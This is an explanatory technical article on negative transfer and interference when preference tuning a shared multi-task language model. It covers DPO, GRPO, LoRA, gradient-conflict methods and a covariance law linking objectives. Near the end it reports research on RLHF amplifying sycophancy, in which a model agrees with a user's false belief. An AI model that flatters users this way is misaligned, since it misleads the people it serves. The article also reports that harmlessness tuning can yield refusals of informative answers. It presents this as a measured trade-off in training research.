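# Negative transfer when preference tuning is applied to a shared multi-task model

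## What is negative transfer in preference tuning, and how is it measured?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after it can already write fluent text and follow simple instructions. It makes the model more likely to give responses that people prefer, or that a scoring model standing in for people rates highly. Most developers want one assistant to handle many tasks and many kinds of user, so they tune a shared model, which uses a single set of weights for all of them. A change to those weights that improves performance on one task can reduce it on another.

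In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) tuned Zephyr-7b-sft-full, an open model with seven billion parameters, only on SafeRLHF, a data set of preferences for harmless responses. The model became safer but less helpful. Its score on Toxigen, a test of how well a model avoids toxic output, rose from 51.60% to 100%. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model decides how often its answers beat another model's, fell from 8.64% to 6.66%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell from 35.30% to 29.02%. Tuning on UltraFeedback instead, a general helpfulness data set, raised the AlpacaEval score to 17.59% but lowered the Toxigen score to 36.10%.

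Negative transfer means that a shared model does worse on a task than a specialist, a model trained for that task alone. The safety-tuned assistant scores 6.66% on AlpacaEval, while the helpfulness specialist scores 17.59%. Such a shortfall comes from interference, in which training for one task or objective harms another through the weights they share. (An objective is a criterion for scoring responses, such as harmlessness, and one prompt can fall under several.) *Addressing Negative Transfer in Diffusion Models* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition for image generators and measures the gap by subtracting the shared model's quality score from the specialist's. Usage varies. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) treats "negative interference" as another name for negative transfer, and work on preference tuning often refers to an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of general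 ability.

The shared model can improve on every task during training and still show negative transfer if the specialists improve more.

### How preference tuning works

Preference tuning uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or a scoring model has marked as better. These choices are usually described with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$. The probability that someone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a one-unit lead for $y_1$ gives about 73%.

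Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs to tune a model in three stages. Developers first fine-tune the language model on good example answers. They then train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model that outputs a single number, to score the preferred response in each pair above the rejected one. Finally, they train the language model to raise the expected reward score of its responses, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

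Conflict can arise in the reward model, before the language model has changed. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) gives the example of a request about an email that a cautious reader might take for a breach of privacy. A reward model trained only on harmlessness scored a refusal above the informative answer. Reward models trained on helpfulness, or on both objectives, did the opposite. The mixed model gives each response a single score, so it cannot satisfy both sets of labels.

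Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their argument starts from the RLHF goal of high reward with a penalty for drift. That goal has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the old probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add to one. Turned around, the solution expresses the reward through the ratio of new to old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so that awkward term cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

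$$\text{DPO loss} = -\,\text{average of}\;\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big),\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from the start of training. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely a response has become since then. The loss falls when this ratio rises for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly changes in the ratios affect the loss, and the logarithm of $\sigma$ gives a badly misordered pair a much larger loss than a well-ordered one. Each gradient step, which adjusts the model's weights, raises the probability of $y_w$, lowers that of $y_l$, and gives more weight to pairs that the model still misorders.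 Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

The loss is averaged only over the pairs in the data set, so if every pair concerns safety, it does not measure a decline in coding.

Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, 64 of them in that work, and each response gets a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so each response is scored only relative to the others for the same prompt. It therefore doesn't need a value model, a second large network that earlier methods used to predict rewards. For example, suppose one of four answers is correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about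 −0.58, and training makes the correct answer more likely. If all four are correct, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias, because it gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers vary little in correctness. When a batch mixes tasks, how strongly each task affects the shared weights therefore depends partly on how often the model already succeeds at it.

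GRPO works with any source of reward. *DeepSeekMath* used scores from a trained reward model, while many later experiments use a verifiable reward, which a program computes, for example by checking the answer to a mathematics problem. Results from verifiable rewards do not necessarily hold for preference data, where there may be no single correct answer because two people can rank the same pair of responses in opposite orders.

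DPO and GRPO can both update every weight in the model or only a small addition to it. The commonest small addition is the LoRA adapter, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_0$. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

where $r$, the rank, is small and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model begins exactly where the original stood. After training, developers can add $BA$ into $W_0$ for good, or store it separately and swap it in when a request needs it. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues put a hundred adapted models at about 354 gigabytes with LoRA, against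 about 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

### Ways to serve several tasks

Joint tuning trains one model on all tasks at the same time, usually by minimising a weighted sum of their losses. If every preference pair has equal weight, the task with the largest data set dominates. Giving every task equal weight avoids this, but an easy task then takes up training that a harder one needed.

Sequential tuning trains one model on one task after another. It suits developers who collect new preferences after earlier training has finished and do not want to start again. With DPO, the reference model usually changes between stages too. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the model from the end of one stage as the reference for the next.

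In merging, developers train specialists separately and combine their weight changes afterwards. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) describes the common methods. Subtracting the starting weights $\theta_0$ from a specialist's weights $\theta_t$ gives a task vector $\tau_t$. Plain averaging adds the mean of these vectors to the starting weights, while task arithmetic adds their sum, scaled by a constant, to give $\theta_0 + \lambda\sum_t\tau_t$. With LoRA, it is better to combine the products $BA$, because merging the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately can give poor results. An inherent drawback of averaging $k$ specialists is that each task vector shrinks to $1/k$ of its length, as *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) notes in a comparison of merging methods.

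The remaining option is to keep the adapters separate and use a router, a component that inspects each request and picks an adapter for it. Training for one task then cannot disturb another task's adapter. But the router can choose wrongly, and a request that needs both caution and detailed help may have no single right adapter. Good scores under this arrangement show that the specialists work, but not that one unified model could hold all the gains, because no single set of weights has yet had to handle every task.

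### What to compare the shared model with

Three baselines are useful, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Comparing the tuned model with the starting model shows whether tuning helped at all. Comparing it with a specialist tuned on a single task shows what that task could have gained on its own. If the specialist had the same data and compute as the shared model, the comparison also helps to show whether sharing caused the shortfall.

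Corrado and colleagues tuned joint models on UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF, pooling the data in one run and sampling equally from each data set in another. In the table, the specialist is the UltraFeedback model for AlpacaEval and IFEval, and the SafeRLHF model for Toxigen.

| Test | Starting model | Specialist | Joint, pooled data | Joint, equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (%) | 8.64 | 17.59 | 6.90 | 15.51 |
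| IFEval (%) | 35.30 | 42.51 | 41.22 | 44.18 |
| Toxigen (%) | 51.60 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 99.93 |

With equal sampling, the joint model scored 15.51% on AlpacaEval, nearly twice the starting score but about two points below the specialist. This is negative transfer by the definition above, though a comparison with the starting model alone would miss it. On IFEval, the same joint model beat the specialist, so sharing may have helped there. With pooled data, the AlpacaEval score ended below the starting score, so the harm depended on how the data was mixed as well as on the tasks.

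A comparison between a shared model and a specialist usually cannot match both data and compute, so researchers should at least state which they held fixed. Suppose a joint run makes 3,000 updates spread evenly over three tasks, and a specialist makes 3,000 updates on one. The shared model gets a third as much training on that task, so it could do worse even without interference. If the joint run instead covers each task's data as often as the specialist did, it makes more updates in total, and the extra training may hide some interference. (In *AutoMixAlign* the specialists together take as many updates as one joint run, so each specialist takes fewer.) Hyperparameters need the same care. *MAPES* (2026), which compares methods for tuning on several values, selects every method's learning rate from the same three candidates, using validation loss on 2,000 held-out pairs.

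The measured gap also depends on how long the specialist was trained. In the language experiments of Horoi and colleagues, which used ordinary supervised training, the specialists averaged 78.2% accuracy after 256 steps and 81.9% after 2,048. The same unified model, if it scored 70%, would be 8.2 points behind the shorter-trained specialists and 11.9 points behind the longer-trained ones.

### Score retained and gain retained

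Reports on unified models often give the comparison with a specialist as a percentage, which can be computed in two ways. Score retained is the unified model's score divided by the specialist's. Gain retained is the unified model's improvement over the starting model divided by the specialist's improvement.

In an invented example, the starting model scores 50, the specialist 60 and the unified model 57. The unified model retains 57/60, or 95%, of the specialist's score, but (57 − 50)/(60 − 50), or 70%, of its gain over the starting model. Only the second figure shows that the unified model lacks 30% of the specialist's improvement. Even with no tuning, the starting model would retain 83% of the specialist's score and 0% of its gain.

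*MergeBench* (2025), a benchmark for merged language models, reports score retained, which it calls "normalized performance", averaged over tasks. A value above 90% may therefore reflect a strong starting model as much as a good merge. *Altair-Nidhogg* reports the share of each specialist's gain that survives. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same form of ratio, called "performance gap recovered", with a weak supervisor as the floor and a strong model trained on correct labels as the ceiling.

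In the table above, the joint model with equal sampling retains 88% of the specialist's AlpacaEval score and 77% of its gain. With pooled data, it retains 39% of the score and −19% of the gain, so it scores below the starting model. On IFEval with equal sampling, it retains 123% of the specialist's gain.

Gain retained is unreliable when the specialist improved only slightly. If the specialist improved by one point, an error of half a point in the unified model's score changes the ratio by fifty percentage points, and if the specialist did not improve at all, the ratio is useless. Papers should therefore report the raw scores alongside it.

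### Seeds, groups and generated text

Training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets things like the order of the data, produce somewhat different models. The tables in *AutoMixAlign* give a single figure per cell with no measure of spread, so the two-point gap on AlpacaEval deserves less confidence than the nine-point gap between the specialist and the starting model. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models, using three seeds for each combination of six model sizes and three kinds of objective. The number of test items also limits which differences can be detected. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares specialists, merged models and a jointly trained model on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. It finds no significant difference between any of them, though all beat the starting model. Two of the merged models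 differed by a net one task. There could still be modest negative transfer that the benchmark is too small to detect.

Some experiments look for interference within a single training run, so they need no specialist for comparison. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) counts an objective as suffering interference if its reward falls from its peak by more than a noise floor and by more than 15% of its observed range, while at least one other objective improves after that peak. This screens out random fluctuations and general collapse, but it misses an objective that rises a little and then plateaus far below what a specialist would have reached.

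An average over tasks can rise even when the model gets worse at most of them. The safety-tuned model at the start of this section scored lower on both helpfulness tests, yet its average over the three tests rose from 31.85% to 45.23% because its Toxigen score rose so much. An average over users can also rise while some users are worse off. If nine users in ten gain two points and the tenth loses ten, the average rises by 0.8. Measuring negative transfer therefore requires a separate score for each task and each user group.

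Finally, many experiments don't evaluate the responses that the tuned model generates. Bhandari and colleagues score fixed pairs of responses by the probabilities that the model assigns to them. Their accuracy measure is the share of pairs on which the model favors the preferred response over the rejected one more than the starting model does, so the starting model gets 50% by construction. After tuning on harmlessness alone, accuracy on the helpfulness pairs fell to 38.1%. This is an easy and repeatable way to detect interference, but it uses text that someone else wrote. A model can widen the gap within a pair while making both responses less likely, and then produce a third response that resembles neither. Finding out whether users would get worse answers requires judging the model's own responses.

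## What does research on multi-task learning say about interference?

Long before preference tuning, researchers trained single networks on several tasks at once, which they called multi-task learning, and expected the tasks to help one another. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) made the usual argument that the training signal for one task carries knowledge that can improve performance on related tasks. One shared network is also easier to maintain than several. But Caruana's argument is about related tasks, and developers often want one network for tasks that have little in common.

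### Early controlled experiments

In *Learning Sparse Sharing Architectures for Multiple Tasks*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2019) paired named-entity recognition with position prediction. Named-entity recognition means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Position prediction, which they invented for the experiment, means stating where each word stands in the sentence. Both tasks used the same sentences and the same small recurrent network.

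| Arrangement | Named-entity recognition | Position prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 71.05 | 99.21 |
| All weights shared below the output layers | 61.62 | 99.50 |
| Overlapping subnetworks | 71.46 | 99.45 |

Full sharing cost named-entity recognition 9.43 points, while position prediction gained 0.29.

The subnetworks in the last row come from pruning. For each task, Sun and colleagues started from the same base network, trained it on that task, deleted the tenth of the weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the remaining weights to their earlier values, and repeated the cycle. They kept the pruned version that did best on held-out data. Then they trained the two subnetworks in alternation, with each batch changing only the weights in its own task's subnetwork. Some weights belong to both subnetworks, so they still learn from both tasks.

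Tasks that sound related can also interfere with each other. On a standard news data set, full sharing between three word-labelling tasks improved part-of-speech tagging by 0.25 points and phrase detection by 1.00, but lowered named-entity recognition by 0.68. On a data set about nine times larger, full sharing improved all three. The second experiment also used a deeper network, so the larger data set may not fully explain the difference.

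A shared network usually has fewer weights in total than a set of specialists, and it could do worse for that reason alone. Maziarz, Kokiopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Flexible Multi-task Networks by Learning Parameter Allocation*, removed this difference by using the same four parallel blocks in both arrangements they compared. Two synthetic tasks either shared all four blocks or had two each. Over 30 runs of each experiment, sharing lowered the average loss when the tasks were identical apart from noise and raised it when they were unrelated. Each unrelated task did worse under sharing even though it could use twice as many blocks, so the harm came from the other task's updates. The network was deliberately small enough to make the tasks compete, and a larger one might have shown less harm.

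### Methods that adjust the gradients

Other researchers kept all the weights shared and changed how they combined the tasks' gradients. A task's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that task's loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Ordinary joint tuning adds the tasks' gradients, so a task with a much larger gradient can almost entirely determine the direction of the update.

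In *GradNorm*, Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained a network on two artificial tasks of the same form, one with outputs a hundred times larger than the other's. The squared errors on that task were about ten thousand times larger, and with equal task weights the network could not properly learn the task with smaller outputs.

GradNorm corrects the imbalance by changing the task weights during training. At each step it measures the length of every task's weighted gradient, usually at the last shared layer, and takes the average. It also divides each task's current loss by its starting loss, to find which tasks are lagging. The target length for task $i$ is

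$$\text{target}_i = \text{average length}\times r_i^{\alpha}$$

where $r_i$ is the task's loss ratio divided by the average loss ratio, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method favours lagging tasks. GradNorm then moves each task weight so that the gradient's length approaches its target, and rescales the weights to keep their sum constant. Suppose two gradients have lengths 10 and 1, with an average of 5.5. If $\alpha$ is 0, both targets are 5.5. If the first task's loss has fallen to 20% of its starting value and the second's only to 60%, then $r$ is 0.5 and 1.5, and with $\alpha=1$ the targets are 2.75 and 8.25.

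Chen and colleagues tested GradNorm on photographs of rooms, using one network to estimate depth, object labels and the orientation of surfaces. With equal loss weights, the orientation error was 0.192, compared with 0.169 for a network trained only on that task. GradNorm reduced the error to 0.174. Training with fixed weights derived from GradNorm reduced it to 0.171 and performed about as well as GradNorm on the other tasks, which suggests that the benefit came from finding good weights rather than from varying them during training.

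Rescaling gradients does not remove a disagreement about direction. PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced, does this by projection. Two gradients conflict when their cosine similarity is negative, meaning that the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. PCGrad then subtracts from each gradient the part that points against the other:

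$$g_1' = g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2$$

and likewise for $g_2$. Take a model with two weights and the gradients $g_1=(4,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$. Their dot product is −4, so they conflict. The first becomes $(4,0)+2(-1,1)=(2,2)$, which is at right angles to $g_2$. The second becomes $(-1,1)+\tfrac14(4,0)=(0,1)$, at right angles to $g_1$. PCGrad adds the two and steps against $(2,3)$, where ordinary training would step against $(3,1)$. For a small step, the change in a task's loss is about minus the step size times the dot product of its original gradient with the combined one. With a step size of 0.01:

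| Method | Combined gradient | Change in task 1's loss | Change in task 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | −0.006 | −0.006 |

Simply summing the two tasks' gradients harms the second task. PCGrad helps both tasks, though the first improves less than it does with the simple sum. With more than two tasks, PCGrad repeats the projection for each task's gradient against the other tasks' gradients in random order.

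Désidéri published MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm in the last row, in 2012, and Sener and Koltun applied it to deep networks in 2018. It finds the shortest weighted average of the task gradients, which here is about 23% of $g_1$ and 77% of $g_2$. A small step against that vector lowers every task's loss, in this example by the same amount. When the shortest vector is zero, no direction helps every task, and MGDA stops. It can stop too early. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues point out in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) that the shortest vector is zero wherever two task gradients are exactly opposite, even if the total loss could still fall.

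CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent) searches near the average gradient for the direction that most improves whichever task would otherwise gain least. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticises PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step, unlike MGDA and CAGrad. PCGrad also depends on the random order of its projections, which casts some doubt on the idea that the "conflicting" part of a gradient should always be removed.

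### Grouping tasks by affinity

A developer can also avoid some interference by choosing which tasks to train together. This requires a measure of affinity, or how much training on one task helps another. One measure, from Fifty and colleagues (2021), is the proportional fall in task B's loss after a single training step on task A. If B's loss falls from 2.00 to 1.90, the affinity of A for B is 0.05, and if it rises, the affinity is negative. Another measure, which takes less compute, is the average cosine similarity between the two tasks' gradients over training.

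Go and colleagues used the cosine measure on image generators, which learn to remove noise from pictures at many noise levels. They treated each level as a task and found that affinity fell steadily as the levels grew further apart. To test for negative transfer, they divided the levels into five ranges and trained a specialist on each. In three of the five ranges, the specialist produced better images than the shared model. They then used affinity to sort thousands of noise levels into a few contiguous groups, so that methods such as PCGrad had only a few gradients to compare.

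Groups can overlap. In the pruning experiments, the overlap between two tasks' subnetworks gives another estimate of how related the tasks are. Sun and colleagues found an overlap of 0.50 between part-of-speech tagging and phrase detection, and giving each task its own subnetwork beat full sharing by only 0.05 points. For part-of-speech tagging and named-entity recognition, the overlap was 0.18 and the advantage over full sharing was 0.4 points. Three pairs of tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the early belief that sharing works best between related tasks.

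### Do fixed weights work as well?

Two studies in 2022 challenged the view, standard by 2021, that conflicting gradients hold back shared models and that special training methods fix this. The evidence for that view included gains of more than 30 percentage points that Yu and colleagues reported in multi-task reinforcement learning.

Kurin and colleagues added up the task losses with equal weights and used standard protections against overfitting, such as penalties on large network weights, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and early stopping. No specialized multi-task method consistently beat this baseline on three image benchmarks and a set of simulated robot tasks. The specialized methods were often much slower because most need a separate gradient for every task. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as equal weighting per pass through a data set of faces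 with 40 attributes to predict. On 50 robot tasks, training with equal weights took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA needed more than a week.

They suggest that the special methods work partly by preventing overfitting. In the faces experiment without regularisation, equal weights and most of the special methods all quickly drove the training losses towards their minimum. The network could already fit all the tasks, so the difficulty was performing well on new data. They say that this explanation is only partial and that equal weights may fail in settings they did not test. With three runs per method on the faces data, they could also have missed a small real advantage.

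Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the fixed weights in a weighted sum of the tasks' losses. Minimising such a sum is a form of scalarisation, which combines several objectives into one number. Each choice of weights gives a different compromise between tasks, and the best compromises form a curve on which one task can improve only if another gets worse. If all the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), a suitable choice of weights can reach any point on the curve, and no other algorithm can do better. This guarantee does not cover neural networks, so Xin and colleagues tested the claim by training models to translate from English into two languages. GradNorm, PCGrad and MGDA all produced models on the curve that fixed weights had traced. In most runs, the weights these methods gave the tasks barely changed during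 training.

Xin and colleagues attribute the gains reported in earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines. On the faces data, the published error for MGDA ranges from 8.25% to 10.82%, a much wider spread than the differences between methods in their own runs. In a simulation based on their translation experiments, searching only three learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed, so a comparison can favour the wrong method even if it includes several seeds.

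The two studies disagree about how well it works to weight every task's loss equally. On a data set of street scenes, the loss for labelling objects is about ten times the loss for estimating depth. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive on this data set, while Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs between the tasks gave object labelling less than 20% of the weight. The second result may apply better to preference data, since the joint models in *AutoMixAlign* also depended heavily on how the data was balanced.

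The criticism is a strong argument against the claim that special methods reach better models, but a weaker one against using them to avoid a full search over task weights. Xin and colleagues had only two tasks, yet they trained 54 models for each curve, covering every combination of nine sampling rates and six learning rates. With ten tasks, a full search would be impractical, and a method that finds reasonable weights in one run could be useful even if the result is no better than the best fixed weights. Neither study used preference pairs. Xin and colleagues left open whether their findings extend to reinforcement learning, though Kurin and colleagues' robot experiments suggest they might.

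### Languages, model size and data balance

Translation is a useful test of interference because the tasks have the same form but very different amounts of data. Xin and colleagues paired French (41 million training examples) with Chinese (26 million), German (4.5 million) or Romanian (0.6 million). They used a small model of 120 million parameters to make the languages compete for capacity.

With Chinese and German, a larger share of French examples improved French and worsened the other language, as expected. With Romanian, this trade-off appeared in the training loss but not on test sentences, where a mixture of about 30% Romanian and 70% French was best for both languages. The special methods settled near equal weights and did significantly worse, because the model overfitted the small Romanian data set. A low score for a language with little data in a shared model may therefore result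 from seeing the same examples too often, which removing gradient conflicts would not correct.

When Xin and colleagues deepened a network for French and Chinese in stages to 187 million parameters, each deeper model achieved better trade-offs between the two languages. The largest ran at 5.48 training steps per second, slightly faster than the smallest model with MGDA (4.81), so enlarging the model was a better use of extra computation than MGDA. Single-language models would probably also improve with size, but the experiment included none, so it does not establish whether the gap between them and the shared model narrowed.

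### Do conflicting gradients predict harm?

There are good reasons to be cautious about counting conflicting gradients as evidence of interference, as many papers do. Yu and colleagues themselves wrote that conflict is not harmful on its own, but causes trouble when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, so that a step overshoots. Conflict is also to be expected at the end of successful joint training. When the weighted sum of two tasks' losses reaches its minimum, their weighted gradients add to zero. Unless both are zero, they point in exactly opposite directions, even if no better compromise exists nearby.

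Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MorphAct*, measured conflict and harm in the same model, a robot policy that takes in images and instructions and outputs movements. They used 65 kitchen tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on a tap, and compared gradients from small batches of demonstrations. Gradients from different tasks conflicted in 47.8% of comparisons in the part of the model that handles vision and language, and in 48.3% in the part that produces movements. In the control, two batches from the same task also often conflicted, in 38.9% and 42.7% of comparisons respectively.

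Most of this conflict, then, would appear even between batches from the same task. In a model with billions of weights, gradients from small batches are noisy and nearly at right angles, so the sign of their cosine is close to random. Averaging over 16 rounds of sampling gives a clearer signal. In the vision and language part, 43% of pairs of different tasks had a negative average cosine, compared with 17% of same-task pairs.

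Liu and colleagues also took single training steps on one task and measured the loss on others. All 260 steps lowered the loss on the batch that produced them. On other tasks, the loss rose in 8,310 cases and fell in 8,326. On fresh batches from the same task, it rose in 133 cases and fell in 127. A step was therefore about as likely to raise the loss on new examples of its own task as on a different task. On average, as expected, a step slightly lowered the loss on its own task and slightly raised it on others. But the largest rise on any other task was 0.8%, and a single step from one checkpoint provides little evidence of what thousands of steps would do. The experiment also measured only loss, not whether the robot became worse at any task.

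The proposed remedy is a network that generates small, LoRA-like weight changes to suit the current situation. On a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, it raised another robot policy's average success rate from 93.05% to 97.20%. A variant that generated one fixed change per task reached only 88.25%, below the original policy. If conflict between tasks had been the main problem, this variant should have helped. The gain seems to have come from adapting to what the robot sees at each moment, so counting conflicts between tasks would not have predicted it.

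## How can a preference update help one task and harm another?

A preference update can help one task and harm another in two ways. In the first, two objectives conflict over the same response. If someone asks why their code fails, a long answer may be more accurate and a short one easier to read, so training for brevity can reduce accuracy on that prompt. In the second, the prompts differ and the tasks don't conflict. A model can refuse to explain how to make a poison and also write a good sorting function, but learning to refuse changes weights that it also uses for code, which can make its code worse.

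If a model kept a separate list of response probabilities for every prompt, training on the poison question would not change the list for the sorting function, so shared-weight interference could not occur. Competing objectives would still be a problem, because the brief answer and the accurate answer to the same prompt are in the same list, and one can gain probability only if other responses lose it.

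Separate adapters keep updates for different tasks apart, as the table does for prompts, so training a safety adapter never changes the weights of a coding adapter. But when a user wants a single answer that is both accurate and brief, an adapter for accuracy and an adapter for brevity would give two different answers.

Experiments already described show both problems. In Tanwar and Atanasova's email example, the reward scores for harmlessness and helpfulness favoured opposite responses to the same prompt. Corrado and colleagues tuned a model only on safety data, and its score fell on AlpacaEval, whose prompts were not in that data, so the harm came through the shared weights.

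### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang, in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for competing objectives. Take one prompt, and let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$. Each response has a reward $r_m(y)$ for every objective $m$ and a combined score $s(y)$, usually a weighted sum of those rewards. An idealised training step moves the model to the distribution with the highest average score, minus a penalty of $1/\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$. The step size $\eta$ sets how far the model can move. This is the RLHF problem again, with the current model as the reference, so it has the same kind of exact solution:

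$$p^+(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\eta s}\big]$$

When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta s(y)}$ is about $1+\eta s(y)$, and $Z$ is about $1+\eta\bar s$, where $\bar s$ is the average score. Dividing one by the other gives

$$p^+(y)\approx p(y)\,\big[1+\eta\,(s(y)-\bar s)\big]$$

A response therefore gains probability if its score is above average and loses probability if it is below. To find the effect on objective $m$, multiply both sides by $r_m(y)$ and add up over all responses. The first term on the right becomes the old expected reward. The second becomes $\eta$ times $\mathbb{E}[r_m s]-\mathbb{E}[r_m]\,\bar s$, which is the covariance of $r_m$ and $s$. So

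$$\text{change in }\mathbb{E}[r_m]\approx\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)$$

with an error of order $\eta^2$. For a whole data set, average the covariance over prompts. An objective improves if the responses with high combined scores also tend to do well on that objective, and it declines if they tend to do badly.

With a weighted sum $s=\sum_j\lambda_j r_j$, the covariance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)=\lambda_m\mathrm{Var}(r_m)+\sum_{j\neq m}\lambda_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j)$$

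The first part is never negative, so an objective's own weight never hurts it. The other objectives can outweigh this part if their rewards tend to be high where $r_m$ is low. If every response gets the same reward on objective $m$, both parts are zero, so giving accuracy more weight has no effect on a problem that the model never solves.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a prompt, each half the time.

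| Answer | Accuracy | Concision | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With only two answers, the covariance is the product of their probabilities, the difference in accuracy and the difference in score. Equal weights on accuracy and concision give 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.10 = +0.025, so training raises accuracy. With weights of 0.3 on accuracy and 0.7 on concision, the correct answer scores 0.26 lower than the wrong one, and the covariance is −0.065. By the law, a step of size 1 should then lower expected accuracy from 0.5 to 0.435, which matches the exact solution to three decimal places. Accuracy falls whenever its weight is below about 44%, even though the developer still rewards correct answers.

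Equal weights don't improve both objectives, because the covariance of concision is then −0.02. With only these two answers, any change in their probabilities makes one objective worse.

Suppose the model can also give a third answer that is both correct and short, with a reward of 1 on each objective, and that all three answers are equally likely. With the same weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the covariance is about +0.004 for accuracy and +0.073 for concision, so both improve. Whether the objectives conflict therefore depends on both the weights and the answers the model already gives. The idealised step only changes the probabilities of those answers, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

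The covariance also changes during training. In the two-answer case with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, ten steps of size 1 reduce expected accuracy to about 0.07. By then the covariance is only −0.017, because the model almost always gives the wrong answer. A covariance near zero late in training can therefore mean that the model has already lost most of its accuracy.

GRPO divides scores by the group's standard deviation, which keeps the sign of the covariance on any single prompt but changes how much each prompt counts in the average. Say accuracy has a covariance of −0.01 on one prompt, where scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, and +0.05 on another, where the standard deviation is 0.5. The average covariance is +0.02 with plain scores but −0.05 after the division. GRPO also clips its updates, ignoring a token's contribution once the token's probability has moved too far in the rewarded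 direction. Lu and Jiang prove that if clipping removes a small enough part of the update, an objective that would improve without clipping still doesn't decline, to first order.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

Most of the rewards in Lu and Jiang's experiments are fixed rules. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the same law for a reward learned from preference pairs. They study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, so the competing criteria are agreement and truth. They also give a version that is exact for a step of any size. For any measurable behaviour $g$ and reward $r$,

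$$\text{change in }\mathbb{E}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\,e^{\eta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta r}\big]}$$

DPO is designed to reach the same solution as RLHF, so the formula also applies to DPO if there is unlimited data and the model is flexible enough.

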